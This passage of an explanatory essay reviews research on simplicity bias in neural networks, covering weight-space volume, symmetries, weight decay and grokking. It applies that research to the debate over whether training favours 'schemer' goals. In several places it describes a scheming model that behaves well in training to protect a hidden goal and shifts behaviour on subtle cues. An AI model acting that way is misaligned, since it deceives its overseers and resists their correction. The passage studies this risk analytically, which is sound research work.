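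Mingard and colleagues found that an individual simple function appeared far more often than an individual complex one. They measured a function's complexity, K, by how well a standard compression method shortens the list of its 128 outputs. The probability of a single function fell roughly as 2⁻ᴷ, while the number of functions with complexity K grows as 2ᴷ. The two nearly cancelled, so the network was about equally likely to produce a function at any level of complexity. By contrast, choosing functions uniformly at random would almost always give a complex one.

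This bias involves no collapse, because the weights are random. The functions are simple because many different weight settings produce them.

To test whether the bias toward simple functions matters for learning, Mingard and colleagues weakened it by drawing a tanh network's starting weights from a wider distribution. They trained the network on 64 of the 128 inputs and tested it on the rest. With starting weights eight times as large, the network did much worse on simple targets. Its simplest functions were still about 10²⁵ times as likely as an average function, but this wasn't enough to offset the huge number of complex functions, and SGD did not compensate.

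Larger starting weights also change the gradients, so this comparison alone can't isolate the bias. But Mingard and colleagues also predicted the results of SGD accurately by combining the bias with how well each function fits the data. They recorded each function as soon as the network fitted all its training examples, so noise and weight decay had no time afterwards to remove neurons. For these small problems, simplicity comes mostly from how weights map to functions, with little need for noise or weight decay to act after the network fits the data.

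Mingard's result also bears on the debate about counting. Hardly any of the 2⁶⁴ functions that fit the 64 training inputs generalise well, and choosing among them uniformly gives test accuracy no better than chance, as Belrose and Pope's parody predicts. If we instead choose each function in proportion to how often random weights produce it, we should expect generalisation. Byrnes is therefore right, at least in this case, that the parody fails once we count weight settings. But nobody has measured how often random weights produce each of the goals a large model might have.

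Singular learning theory, which the statistician Sumio Watanabe developed, describes a related effect. It concerns how quickly the volume of weight settings that nearly fit the data shrinks as the required fit gets closer. In the two-weight model with both weights between −1 and 1, the settings whose product is within 0.001 of zero cover an area of 0.032, while those whose product is within 0.001 of 0.5 cover only 0.0028. The first area is about 11 times as large because two valleys, u = 0 and w = 0, cross at the invariant set.

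According to singular learning theory, parameter symmetries can also favour simple solutions by affecting how much of weight space implements each function. The theory describes weights sampled in proportion to how well they explain the data. Applying it to SGD requires assuming that training explores weight space in roughly the same way.

### What symmetries favour at equilibrium

Portilheiro, Liebana and colleagues (2026), in *Renormalized Entropy from Symmetries*, calculate which functions symmetries favour after unlimited training. They use Langevin dynamics, which is gradient flow plus random noise of equal strength in every direction. With weight decay, the weights eventually settle into a known distribution:

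probability ∝ exp(−(loss + decay penalty)/T),

where the temperature T sets the strength of the noise. The probability of a function is the total over all the weights that compute it.

Without decay this total is infinite, because the weights can move along a rescaling curve without limit. Portilheiro and colleagues therefore let the decay shrink toward zero and divide out the growth that all functions share. The logarithm of what remains is the renormalised entropy, and functions with higher entropy are more likely.

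The result depends on whether the noise or the weight decay goes to zero first. If the noise does, the familiar effects of weight decay appear, such as balanced layers and the nuclear-norm penalty. If the decay does, the two-weight model favours no particular product of its weights. The elevenfold advantage of a zero product in the earlier example came from restricting the weights to between −1 and 1. With bounds of ±1,000, the advantage falls to a factor of about 1.5, and it disappears as the bounds grow.

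For products of matrices, symmetry alone still favours products that are close to losing rank. With two 2-by-2 matrices, a product's relative weight is the average, over all input directions, of the reciprocal of the factor by which it stretches each direction. A product with singular values 1 and 0.01 therefore gets about 3.8 times the weight of one with singular values 1 and 1.

The data can easily outweigh this. Suppose the target is the identity matrix, the loss is half the squared error and T is 0.2, as in the paper's simulations. Shrinking one singular value of the product from 1 to 0.01 raises the loss by 0.49, which by itself lowers the probability density by a factor of about 12. Including the factor of 3.8, the density is still only about a third of the target's.

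Noise in real training can be much weaker. In the earlier SGD example, with a learning rate of 0.1 and a mean squared slope of 0.01, the equivalent temperature is about 0.0005 when the weights are near 1. At that temperature, a factor of 3.8 offsets a difference in loss of only about 0.0007. Like the effect of weight decay, the preference would matter for directions that barely reduce the loss.

ReLU networks have a far more extreme equilibrium. In a network with several hidden layers, or with biases, a region of weight space gives zero output for every input, for example where all the weights in a middle layer are negative. As decay weakens, the weights spread over a larger volume. Almost every nonzero function then has enormous outputs and therefore a huge loss, while the zero function's loss stays the same. Portilheiro and colleagues prove that the probability of zero output approaches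 one in this limit, and call this "heat death". In simulations of a small network without decay, neurons died over time and the loss rose.

Useful ReLU models exist, so their training must stop long before this point or follow different dynamics. The proof also depends on a region of positive volume where the output is exactly zero. Networks that use SiLU or GELU have no such region.

The time needed to reach equilibrium is another problem. For diagonal networks, in which each input has its own product of weights, Portilheiro and colleagues prove that training without decay approaches the predicted distribution. Their bound on the remaining difference shrinks only in proportion to

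1/√(log t),

where t is the training time. To halve it, the logarithm has to become four times as large, so t has to rise from 1,000 to about 10¹². This is an upper limit on the difference, and the simulations came close to the prediction much sooner. But in diagonal networks the predicted distribution has no preference for simple functions. For matrix products and ReLU networks, where there is a preference, only simulations connect it to training without decay.

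This theory differs from practice most in the type of noise. Langevin noise pushes the weights along rescaling curves, so they drift apart without limit, whereas mini-batch noise drives them to a noise equilibrium. Portilheiro and colleagues acknowledge the difference and leave SGD as an open question. Their result shows that symmetries can in principle favour low rank and inactive neurons, but not how strongly they do so in ordinary training.

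### From a simple function to a particular goal

Even if training strongly favoured simple solutions, we could use that to predict an AI's goals only after settling what "simple" means, because different definitions give different predictions.

| Meaning of "simple" | Does collapse make a network simpler in this sense? | Effect on scheming |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer parameters in use | Yes | Unclear: a schemer may have a shorter goal but need more parameters for reasoning (Carlsmith) |
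| Shorter program | Not necessarily | Favours it if the intended goal is complex (Hubinger) |
| Less computation | Often | Counts against it (Hubinger) |
| Output changes slowly as the input changes | Not necessarily | Counts against it, because a schemer has to change its behaviour on subtle cues (Belrose and Pope) |

How simplicity influences training matters as much as how we define it. Carlsmith's saving of 50 parameters is negligible if it only frees space for other tasks. But if a goal's probability fell as 2⁻ᴷ, as it did for Mingard's binary functions, a goal with a description 50 bits shorter would be 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵, times as likely, so a tiny share of a model's capacity could decide which goal the model learns.

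Carlsmith's small estimate therefore doesn't settle the question, and neither does Mingard's exponential law. The law describes complete functions of seven input bits, whereas a goal is at most one part of a large model's function. Belrose and Pope doubt that models have a separate component for a goal. On their view, a goal is a way of describing behaviour, so it makes little sense to ask how many bits it takes apart from the rest of the network.

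Weight decay also acts too indirectly to settle the matter. It can favour one of several solutions that fit the data equally well, as it does on the hyperbola in the two-weight model. But it works there because a continuous path of equally good solutions connects the start to the balanced point. A path between models with different goals might pass through models that pursue a mixture of both goals and perform worse than either. Weight decay would then have to overcome the increase in loss along the path, even if the models at its two ends behaved identically in training.

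A small change to the training data can change which goal an agent learns. In one experiment, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always at the right-hand end of a video game level, and the agent learned to go right instead of seeking the coin. Placing the coin at random in just a few per cent of the training levels fixed this, according to a comment on Belrose and Pope. The agent then learned the intended goal, even though many odd goals would still have fitted those levels.

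Byrnes objects that this wouldn't work against a capable schemer, which would give the right answers on the new levels too. The game-playing agent couldn't do that, so the experiment doesn't test that case. It does show that when two goals lead to different behaviour in training, a little data can outweigh whatever made the wrong goal easier to learn.

### Does training erase unused circuits?

In one version of the simplicity argument, weight decay removes any circuit (a group of weights that together perform a task) that a model no longer needs. The best-known example is grokking. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113, using 30 per cent of all possible pairs. The model memorised its examples in about 1,400 steps, then developed a general method while the memorised answers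 were still in place. Between about steps 9,400 and 14,000, weight decay removed most of the memorisation, and performance on new pairs rose sharply.

The two-weight penalty helps explain why such a clean-up can be nearly complete. Suppose two circuits contribute to the same output, and one produces twice as much output per unit of strength as the other. If each circuit's strength is a single weight, decay penalises the square of the strength, and the penalty for a given total output is smallest when 80 per cent comes from the more efficient circuit and 20 per cent from the other. If each strength is instead a product of two balanced weights, the penalty is proportional to the strength itself and is smallest when all the output comes from the more efficient circuit.

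Conditions in this experiment strongly favoured weight decay. At λ = 1 and a learning rate of 0.001, the decay timescale was 1,000 steps, and the clean-up took about 4.6 times that long. The model also trained on all its examples at every step, so no mini-batch noise kept the old weights from shrinking.

For Llama 2 7B, 4.6 timescales would take about 153,000 steps at the peak learning rate, nearly a third of the run. The learning rate is lower late in training, so decay acts more slowly. The table shows how much of a circuit remains at the end of the run, depending on when it stops receiving any gradient.

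| Circuit receives no gradient | Timescales left | Each weight keeps | A product of two weights keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the start | 8.2 | 0.03% | Almost nothing |
| From halfway through | 2.0 | 14% | 2% |
| During the last tenth | 0.16 | 85% | 72% |

Decay can therefore erase circuits that fall out of use early in a long run, but not those that fall out of use near the end. It has even less effect during fine-tuning. With 10,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.00001 and λ = 0.1, decay removes only 1 per cent of each unused weight. New gradients can still overwrite a circuit, but whether they do depends on the fine-tuning data.

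Weight decay also removes a circuit only if it is unused. If a circuit still receives noisy gradients, AdamW keeps its weights near the noise floor, and a weak but consistent signal is enough to sustain them. Memorised content stays more useful in language models than in the addition model, because a general method for addition makes memorised sums redundant, but no general rule replaces a memorised date or name.

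Grokking is therefore weak evidence about language models at their default settings. Hubinger uses it to suggest that training converges on the same simple solution whatever path it takes, but in Yunis and colleagues' runs with few examples, the model generalised only with weight decay.

The circuit for a schemer's goal would also be in use during training. In Hubinger's account, the model performs well because it reasons from its goal to the expected behaviour. Removing the goal would harm performance, so gradients would help to maintain it. The loss would no longer favour one long-term goal over another, but Hubinger notes that regularisation could still change the goal at that stage.

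Carlsmith points out that if training kept replacing goals with simpler ones, a schemer couldn't protect its original goal by behaving well, and so would have less reason to scheme. Slow decay weakens the case that training will select the simplest possible goal, but it also makes it easier for a goal that formed early to survive.
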